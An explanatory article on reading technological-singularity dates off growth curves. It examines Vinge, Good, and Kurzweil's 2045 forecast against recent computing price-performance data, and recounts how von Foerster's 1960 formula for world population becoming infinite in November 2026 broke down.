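# Forecasting a technological singularity from growth curves, and whether slow institutions would flatten them

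## What does it mean to read a singularity off a curve?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. Most writers who expect one think it will come from machines more intelligent than people. Some also offer a date, commonly by fitting a formula to the long-term growth of something such as world population, economic output or the computing power that a dollar buys, then running the formula forward until it gives an extraordinary result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045 in roughly this way. Critics answer that growth curves flatten. They also point out that people, firms and governments take up new technology slowly, which is why the philosopher Max More expects a fast but continuous "Surge" rather than a sudden break.

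Much of the disagreement is about what forecasters can learn from a growth curve. Some formulas become infinite at a specific date, but others, including the ordinary exponential, have no special date, so the forecaster has to base one on something other than the formula. The word "singularity" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings, which don't all apply to the same kind of curve.

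### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" came to this subject from mathematics. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, not quoting von Neumann, and he gave no formula or date for the singularity.

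The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. He considered a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

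Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence. According to his own list of works, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, the idea first appeared in print in a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four routes to such intelligence: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. Any of these would bring a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

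That range rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. So Vinge was also reading a date off a curve, although a chart of hardware doesn't show the event he was predicting, the creation of a superhuman mind. Vinge still found the range reasonable in *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint with notes from 2003.

### Four meanings of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Four of them matter for forecasts from growth curves.

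In the purely mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when a formula goes to infinity at a finite date, called its blow-up date. Hardly anyone believes a real quantity would do this, as Sandberg notes, but several well-known forecasts use formulas that do.

A singularity can also be a prediction horizon, a point past which people today cannot foresee events. Vinge used the term this way, and Kurzweil adopted a milder version. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compared it to the event horizon around a black hole, where density is high enough, though not infinite, to make it hard to see in from outside.

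Most philosophers now use "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core sense of the word, between a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence both going to infinity). Thorstad (2024), a critic of the idea, describes it similarly, as artificial agents improving their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until human history undergoes a fundamental discontinuity.

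Finally, "singularity" can mean a very rapid historical transition from one form of society to another, whatever the cause. Even among believers, the speed of the transition is unsettled. In the 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff" lasting a few hundred hours from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades, perhaps more than a century.

One of these meanings can hold without the others. A formula for world population can go to infinity without involving any intelligent machines. An intelligence explosion could stop at the limits of physics, as Chalmers allows, without anything becoming infinite. Some of the meanings also conflict in their strong forms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gave the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human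 machines to describe the year 2099. That person assumes that the future stays predictable, which a strict prediction horizon rules out. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace after machines far quicker than human engineers have taken over the work, which contradicts the intelligence explosion.

### Growth that stays finite and growth that does not

A single equation covers the main cases:

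dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, dx/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k sets the pace. The exponent p determines how strongly growth depends on current size. If p is below 1, x keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p equals 1, the percentage rate and the doubling time stay constant, and the growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with size, doubling times shrink towards zero, and the growth is hyperbolic.

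Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, becomes infinite in a finite time. If x = 1 today and k = 0.02, both begin by growing at 2 per cent a year. Under the exponential equation, dx/dt = 0.02x, x reaches 2.7 after 50 years. Under the hyperbolic equation, dx/dt = 0.02x², the first doubling takes 25 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … converges to 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. At year 49 the value is still only 50, but it grows without limit during the following year.

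Chalmers applies the same arithmetic to what he calls a speed explosion. Suppose that human-level artificial intelligence designs computer processors, and that doubling their speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on the new processors and work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The infinite series of doublings would be over within four years, though Chalmers adds that physical limits would interrupt it.

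A modest change in the exponent p can move the blow-up date by centuries. Starting from x = 1, the formula becomes infinite after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. With k at 0.02, that is 50 years when p is 2, 100 years when p is 1.5, and 500 years when p is 1.1.

Some economists exclude exponents above 1 from the start. Sandberg discusses a paper on the growth of knowledge that requires any plausible model to keep knowledge finite at every date, and therefore concludes that only exponential growth is plausible. Sandberg objects that a model can be useful without holding forever. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. The objection seems right, but if the formula must fail before the blow-up date, forecasters can at best treat that date as a time by which something outside the formula will have taken over. They can't use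 the formula to predict what that will be.

Double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, is faster than exponential growth but, unlike hyperbolic growth, never reaches infinity in a finite time. If x starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year, and that rate itself grows by 2 per cent a year, x reaches 5.6 after 50 years, about 600 after 100 years and about 190 million after 150 years.

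The S-curve, or logistic curve, levels off as it approaches a ceiling, K. Its equation, dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K), is the equation for exponential growth multiplied by the factor (1 − x/K). While x is small relative to K, this factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the factor approaches zero and growth stops. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if the universe held only a finite stock of useful facts and the remaining ones became increasingly hard to find.

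All four curves below start at 1 and grow at about 2 per cent in the first year.

| Growth law | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.67 | 6.95 |
| Exponential | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Double exponential | 1.25 | 1.91 | 5.57 | 595 |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 1.25 | 2.00 | infinite | – |

After ten years the four curves differ by less than 3 per cent, which is within the error of most historical statistics. The S-curve and the exponential remain close for a century. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) calculated that an exponential rises 15 per cent above the matching S-curve only once the S-curve has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. Modis thinks most readers would accept that gap as clear. At that point the quantity can still grow about sevenfold.

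Telling a very fast finite curve from an infinite one can be harder still. Sandberg gives two growth laws that differ only in a logarithmic term. Applied to the 2 per cent example, the first multiplies the exponential's yearly gain by 1 + ln x, which produces exactly the double exponential in the table and stays finite for ever. The second multiplies it by 1 + (ln x)² and becomes infinite in year 79. In year 50 the second curve is at 4.7 and the first is at 5.6, so anyone comparing their heights then would pick the wrong one as the runaway.

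### The knee that moves

Popular accounts of exponential growth often mention a "knee", the place where a nearly flat curve suddenly turns steeply upward. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote of such growth that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) quoted this sentence and objected that exponential curves do not have knees. Modis makes the same point.

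A chart of the 2 per cent exponential shows why. If the chart runs from year 0 to year 100, the curve reaches 7.4 and passes half that height in year 65, so the steep part seems to begin around then. If the chart runs to year 200, the curve reaches 55 and passes half that height in year 165, and the stretch around year 65 that looked steep before is almost flat. However far the chart runs, the steep part seems to begin a few decades before its right-hand edge. On any chart that ends today or a little later, the explosion will therefore seem to be just starting.

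An exponential curve has no turning point, because growth by a constant percentage multiplies the value by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. A late stretch of the curve is therefore an enlarged copy of an early one. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the whole curve is a straight line.

In his 2006 reply to a critical essay by the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil grants that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argues that its effects become explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". His example is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million along a curve of the same shape, and the world noticed.

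That is a reasonable defence, but it means the shape of the curve no longer sets the date. The forecaster instead picks the level at which they think the effects become transformative, such as a computer matching the processing power of a human brain, and uses the curve only to convert that level into a year.

Estimates of such a level can differ enormously. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the shortfall might be as large as a factor of ten billion. These estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, the same curve would reach the brain's level about 46 years later under the second estimate.

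A forecaster who does not want to add a threshold can instead claim that growth is faster than exponential, and fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time. The formula then gives a date by itself. But the forecaster has to show that the exponent p is above 1 and will stay there, using data that several other laws may fit about as well. The quantity also cannot literally become infinite on that date.

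A singularity date read off a growth curve describes only the quantity on the vertical axis. Whether that quantity will keep growing is a question about invention, including chips, ideas, research effort and the limits they run into. A forecaster could be right about that and badly wrong about whether hospitals, courts, firms and habits would change at the same speed. Vinge saw this gap in 1993, writing that if technology raced ahead but superhuman intelligence never came, the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

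## How did Kurzweil get from the price of computing to 2045?

Kurzweil's forecast starts from the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He extended its past growth until $1,000 would buy as much computing as one human brain performs, and then as much as all human brains together. By "Singularity" he means a rupture in human history, not infinite growth, so he has to get the year from thresholds like these.

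### From tabulating machines to a brain for $1,000

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, attributed the growth to two feedbacks. First, people use each generation of tools to build the next, as when engineers use better computers to design still better ones. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it. In his account, the first feedback makes progress exponential, and the second makes the percentage growth rate itself rise exponentially. He called this the law of accelerating returns and applied it to all evolution, biological and technological, though he thought information technology allowed the most precise measurements.

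Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much speed $1,000 bought in constant dollars. Moore's law covers only the last part of the chart, because integrated circuits date from about 1958. The earlier technologies were electromechanical tabulators like those of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology followed its own S-curve, and as one neared its limits, another took over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

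On a logarithmic scale, Kurzweil's points curved upwards instead of forming a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. He fitted a double exponential to the data, which can be written as:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The essay's formula has "A13" in place of the year, evidently a spreadsheet cell. The formula gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second for 1900, or one every 28 hours, and 2.5 billion per second for 2000.

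To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion human brains would then perform 2×10²⁶ calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to one brain's around 2023, one cent would buy the same amount around 2037, and $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. He repeated these dates a year later in a published dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002).

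The brain estimate is rough, but Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the dates by only a few years, which is true on his curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved the estimate to 10¹⁶ and kept the 2023 date, since the formula passes both levels within a year of each other. He also gave a figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. The formula reaches that level in 2031, so a thousandfold error moves the date by less than nine years. With a constant doubling time of two years, the same error would move it by twenty.

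### Why 2029, and why 2045?

Kurzweil thought a machine mind would need software as well as hardware, and he expected to get that software mainly by reverse-engineering the brain. This meant scanning the brain in enough detail to work out its methods, then copying them in machines. In the dialogue with More he reported that researchers had already modelled at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he thought it conservative to expect the rest by 2029. He gave the same year for a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text cannot tell the machine from a person, and he had a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

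So the 2029 date depends on a judgement about neuroscience, because the hardware curve only supports the claim that computers would be cheap enough by then. Kurzweil's evidence for software was that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's reconstruction of the book's argument, points out that he showed understanding was growing fast in some sense, but never converted that growth into years or compared it with progress in hardware. His own figures in the dialogue are a reason for some caution, since he estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled only about every six years.

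Why wait another sixteen years for the Singularity? In 2002 Kurzweil answered that a machine passing the Turing test would not by itself change human identity, and that biotechnology, nanotechnology, virtual reality and the other trends would need time to mature. He estimated "around 2045". The 2005 book has a numerical argument, which AI Impacts sets out with page references:

1. The world spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, and this will rise to $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion purchases of $1,000 each.
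2. In the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A year's new machines will then perform at least 10²⁶, about as many as all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's new machines will then perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.

Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 rather than the early 2030s because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not be profound enough by the earlier date. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity is Near*, he linked 2045 to the billionfold figure.

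AI Impacts finds no reason for the choice of a billion. The number might make sense as an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. But if machines matched the whole of humanity in the early 2030s and had the further advantages Kurzweil lists, such as accuracy and instant sharing of knowledge, it is hard to see why that would not already be a rupture. The arithmetic also doesn't quite match the appendix of the same book, where $1,000 doesn't buy the computing power of all human brains until 2049. For 2045 the fitted formula gives 2.4×10²⁴, about forty times less than the third step needs. Four years hardly matter in a forecast of this kind, but the mismatch shows that 2045 is only loosely based on the curve.

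### The equations behind the curve

Kurzweil also offered a model of why growth should be double exponential. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

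To get the second exponential he added spending on computing, N, growing at a steady percentage rate: N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computing, N times V, so:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

The factor multiplying the final W is the percentage growth rate of knowledge, and it grows exponentially over time because spending does. Integrating gives ln W = constant + (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t), so W grows as a double exponential.

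The essay and the dialogue contain a different solution, in which Kurzweil wrote W as a constant times (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C3^(C6·C7·t²), an exponential in t². Its percentage growth rate rises linearly, whereas a double exponential's rises exponentially. Sandberg reproduces the formula as exp(Ct²) but still calls it double exponential. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in the 2005 appendix. The error didn't affect his dates, because he took them from the fitted formula, which is a double exponential.

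Comparing the correct solution with that formula reveals a more serious problem. The fitted exponent grows by a factor of 3.4 per century, so c₄, which is the growth rate of spending on computing in the model, must be about 1.2 per cent a year. At that rate, if spending was $100 billion a year around 2000, it would have been roughly $30 billion a year in 1900, when electromechanical tabulators were the state of the art. Real spending must have grown far faster. The model produces the right type of curve, but its mechanism cannot be what made Kurzweil's data curve upwards.

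Sandberg also questions why spending should grow on a fixed schedule, since better technology makes the economy richer and computers more worth buying. If spending (N) rises in proportion to knowledge (W), the equation becomes the hyperbolic dW/dt = k·W², and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's Singularity stays finite only because he assumed that spending grows independently of knowledge.

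### The exchange with Moravec

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought Kurzweil's first assumption too cautious. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. For example, a better sorting algorithm may halve the work, and a better chip design may double the computation done by the same number of circuits. Computing power V then grows exponentially with knowledge W, so V = exp(W). If computers also produce the knowledge, dW/dt = V, the solution is V = −1/t. Computing power becomes infinite at t = 0, and it doubles each time the time left before that date halves.

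Kurzweil had said something similar in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of personal "laws" from scientists and thinkers. He wrote, "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive." Taken literally, that is Moravec's assumption, which leads to infinity.

The two men agreed that V = exp(W) was too optimistic and V = W too pessimistic. Moravec noted that new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and that searching a growing store of it takes computing power. He therefore looked for the weakest assumption under which knowledge would still become infinite in a finite time. It still did with V = exp(√W), and with V = W², which follows if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Adding a steady human contribution to the latter gives dW/dt = 1 + V = 1 + W², whose solution, W = tan(t), becomes infinite at t = π/2. Growth slowed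 to an exponential only at V = W.

When knowledge, W, grows at the rate dW/dt = V(W), adding a small amount dW takes a time dW/V(W). The time needed to go from today's level, W₀, to infinity is therefore the integral of dW/V(W) from W₀ to infinity. Knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if this integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite at every date.

- For V = W², the integral is 1/W₀, so growth blows up.
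- For V = W, the integral grows like ln W, without limit, so there is no blow-up.
- For V = W·ln W, the integral grows like ln(ln W). It has only reached about 5.4 when W is 10¹⁰⁰, but it too has no limit, so there is no blow-up.
- For V = W·(ln W)², the integral is 1/ln W₀, and the blow-up is back.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) also examines growth rates between the last two cases. Multiplying the rate by the logarithm of the logarithm, and then by further nested logarithms, makes growth much faster but still finite at any given time. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes growth reach infinity in a finite time again.

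Nobody could locate such a boundary from historical data. For example, V = W^1.01 blows up and V = W·ln W does not, yet the first is slower over any range that matters and overtakes the second for good only when W reaches about 10²⁸¹. By comparison, the price-performance of computing (the computation a dollar buys) has risen by a factor of very roughly 10¹⁹ since 1900.

Kurzweil settled on a growth term of the form W·ln W, which keeps W finite at any finite time. His reasons in the 2005 appendix were that the data fitted a double exponential, that the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, and that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. Finite matter and energy don't rule out explosive growth before the limit is reached, however. In the dialogue he accepted that a "rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separates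 the Singularity as a wall from the Singularity as a surge.

All these models also assume that knowledge grows in direct proportion to computing power. In *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), a mailing-list exchange about Moravec's equations, the programmer Hal Finney doubted that this could last, because he expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Diminishing returns would change Kurzweil's result more than Moravec's. Suppose that knowledge grows with total computing raised to some power a below 1. With V = exp(W) the blow-up survives for any positive a, and with V = W² it survives as long as a is above one half. But Kurzweil's equation becomes dW/dt = k·(N·W)^a, and for any a below 1 its double exponential turns into an ordinary exponential, with a growth rate that settles at a·c₄/(1 − a). If a is one half, for example, knowledge ends up growing exactly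 as fast as spending.

### What happened to the curve after 2001

Since then the price-performance of computing has grown more like an ordinary exponential. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reported that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the 2005 book came out. He gives this as a doubling about every sixteen months. His 2001 formula predicts an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the increase he reported.

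The change in doubling time matters more than the missing factor of twenty. In a double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and under the 2001 formula it falls to about ten and a half months by 2026. Kurzweil put the doubling time at a year in 2001, but by 2024 it was longer. He also described his newer chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas his surprising discovery in 2001 had been that the line was not straight.

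We can use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, to check how much computing the formula predicts per dollar, as well as how fast it predicts that amount will grow. For the start of 2026, the formula gives 1.1×10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips bought at the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4×10¹⁵ bit-operations per second per $1,000.

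A bit-operation count weights each operation by the number of bits in the numbers involved, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. The comparison therefore depends on numerical precision:

| What counts as one calculation | Per second per $1,000, end of 2025 | Shortfall against the formula |
|---|---|---|
| One bit-operation | 1.4×10¹⁵ | 80 times |
| One operation on 8-bit numbers | 1.8×10¹⁴ | 630 times |
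| One operation on 16-bit numbers | 8.8×10¹³ | 1,300 times |
| One operation on 32-bit numbers, at the same efficiency | 4.4×10¹³ | 2,500 times |

Eight-bit precision is reasonable for imitating connections between neurons, and AI systems often use it. By that measure, hardware at the end of 2025 had reached the level the formula gave for 2017. Adjusting Kurzweil's $1,000 for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

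In a note in the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that his data from 2000 onwards counted the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. A more generous reading therefore divides the forecast by 100, giving 1.1×10¹⁵ conventional calculations per second. The 32-bit figure is still only 1/25 of that.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks graphics processors at 32-bit precision, with prices in constant 2024 dollars. It uses Epoch AI's data, so it is not a fully independent check. According to its notes, AI training usually runs at lower precision, which is faster, and the prices exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Including those costs would further reduce the computing that $1,000 buys.

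Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain has failed by his own estimates. He gave the date as 2020 in the questions and answers for his 2005 book and as 2023 in its appendix. At the start of 2023, by Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 bought about 7×10¹³ 8-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of even his lower estimate for the brain.

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has recently improved by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 66 per cent, whereas the formula has it more than doubling every year. If the 49 per cent trend continued from the 8-bit figure, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing (10¹⁶) around 2036. It would buy the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil's argument requires for 2045 around 2094, or between 2079 and 2114 across the confidence interval. Spending ten times as much would bring the date for 10²⁶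 forward by only about six years.

These later dates are no more reliable than other long extrapolations, and the trend they extend covers only three years. But they do show how much the 2045 date depended on accelerating growth. Kurzweil's claim that large errors barely matter holds only while doubling times keep shrinking. At a steady 49 per cent a year, each additional factor of ten needed delays the date by nearly six years.

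### The record on AI

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer*, writing that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." He had good grounds for confidence about artificial intelligence. AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. While he was drafting the book, the consensus forecast on the site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 the forecast had moved to 2029, the date he had predicted since 1999, and it later moved to as early as 2026. By then AI systems could write essays and computer code and pass bar exams. Progress has continued quickly since, and 2029 no longer looks like an extreme forecast.

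Kurzweil was roughly right about the timing, but progress did not come by the route he expected. In 2005 he thought it conservative to expect effective models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s, and he expected those models to reveal the algorithms of human intelligence. The advances he celebrates in the 2024 book came instead from artificial neural networks trained on very large amounts of data. The brain partly inspired these networks, but as he explains there, researchers devised the method before anyone knew in detail how biological networks are organised. He had, however, told More in 2002 that reverse-engineering the brain was only one possible route.

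The AI milestones are not evidence for the hardware curve either, since they arrived while the curve was falling behind. Part of the explanation is that AI laboratories spend far more than $1,000 on the hardware for their systems. At late 2025 prices, a million dollars' worth of chips performs about 1.8×10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second, nearly nine times Kurzweil's higher estimate for the brain. Our World in Data notes that better software and algorithms also bring large speedups on the same hardware. The price of a brain's worth of computing may be a better guide to how many people can afford such a machine than to when someone first builds one.

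This helps Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, because a rich laboratory can reach a capability long before $1,000 buys it. It helps his forecast for 2045 much less, because the 2005 book defined that threshold by the amount of computing produced in a year. The 2024 book keeps the year but describes the threshold differently, as the point by which people will have connected their brains to computers and extended their minds "many millions-fold".

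Kurzweil could still be right about 2045 if AI systems speed up research enough to make up the lost ground. But that would be Good's intelligence explosion, and its date can't be predicted from the past price of computing.

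## What happened to the forecast that world population would become infinite in November 2026?

Kurzweil's date is still nineteen years away, but another singularity date has already passed. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that extrapolated the growth of world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. This is a singularity in the purely mathematical sense, so the forecasters did not have to choose a threshold.

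World population was about 8.3 billion in November 2026, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Nobody expected it to be infinite, so it is more useful to ask when and why the formula stopped working, and how early anyone could have noticed.

### The formula and the reasoning behind it

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They then chose the formula's parameters to make the squared errors as small as possible, which gave:

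N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is very close to 1, so the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles each time that number halves. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent.

The authors gave the blow-up date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from mid-2021 to mid-2032. They chose the exact day as a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that they picked 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday. That day is still consistent with their result of 2026.87, which covers any day from about 12 to 16 November.

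The paper also offered a reason for this kind of growth. In most species, individuals compete for food and space, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population follows an S-curve. People can communicate and so form coalitions. The paper suggested that, in the limit, humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, which reduces dangers, improves living conditions and so supports still more people. In *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart makes the same contrast between bacteria, which double at a steady pace in ideal conditions, and people, who can think.

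The paper's mathematical model has the percentage growth rate rise with population. Its fit corresponds to a p of about 2.01 in the equation dx/dt = k·x^p, almost exactly the hyperbolic example with p = 2.

They were confident about the result. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They were extending the record by only 4 per cent. That is true in years, but measured by population size the extrapolation was enormous. The formula has the population doubling fewer than five times between AD 1 and 1960, more than three times between 1960 and 2020, and infinitely often in the remaining six years.

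### The objections in 1961

*Science* printed letters in response, including those in *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), together with the authors' reply. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster wrote a withering answer to one letter, learned at the last minute that it was a joke, and had to revise his answer in a hurry.

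*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) reports that early critics objected to the forecast of human extinction in 2026, the "suspicious simplicity" of the formula and the lack of a model to support it. The last complaint is only partly fair, because the original paper did propose cooperation as a mechanism. But it had no separate measure of cooperation, whose effect was inferred from the same population figures it was meant to explain.

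The formula could not have held even until 2026. A population grows by births minus deaths, so its growth rate can't exceed its birth rate. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, which limits growth to about 3.5 per cent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from the late 1990s onwards, so even if nobody died, the birth rate would have had to rise above its 1960 level and keep rising.

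### The right total at the wrong speed

For three decades the formula nevertheless did well. The table compares its mid-year values with UN population estimates, both in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7 per cent too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11 per cent too low |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | less than 1 per cent |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14 per cent too high |
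| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times the actual figure |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the date of infinite population moves to mid-2032 and the other parameters stay the same, the formula still gives 15.5 billion people for 2020, about twice the real number.

MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. In the table that is the year when the formula looks best, and the growth rates explain why:

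| Decade | Growth per year in the formula | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990s | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000s | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2010s | 9.8% | 1.2% |

The real population grew faster than the formula in the 1960s and moved ahead of it. Its growth then slowed while growth in the formula kept accelerating, and by 1993 the formula had caught up. The two totals matched almost exactly at that moment because the curves were crossing, with the real population growing only half as fast as the formula required.

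Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues found the same break with a test that uses growth rates instead of population totals. On a hyperbola like the forecast's, dividing 1 by the growth rate gives roughly the number of years left before the population becomes infinite, so a growth rate of 2 per cent means about 50 years. Plotted against time, this number should fall to zero in a straight line. In their series of 206 population figures, it follows a straight line for about 290 years, then departs from it about six decades ago.

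Someone who watched only the population totals would have missed the slowdown for a generation. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists among his *Papers on World Population* a 1987 piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, since the formula's figure for that year was about 6 per cent too low. But the growth rate had by then been falling for some twenty years, whereas the formula predicted that it would rise.

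The same check works for forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived, including those that fit hyperbolas to economic output. A forecaster can compare how fast the quantity must be growing now for the formula to hold with how fast it has grown lately. Kurzweil's double exponential already does badly, since the doubling time for computing lengthened after 2001. But growth rates are noisier than totals, so one low reading is weak evidence against a formula. Famine in China cut world population growth around 1960, and a few years later the growth rate reached its all-time peak. The 1970s and 1980s gave stronger evidence because the rate failed to recover over two decades in which the formula required it to rise by about half.

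### Fewer children

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children, which is what has happened. The world's birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk. Governments forced some of the decline, most notoriously in China, which restricted most urban couples to one child for over three decades. But birth rates also fell in many countries that set no limit.

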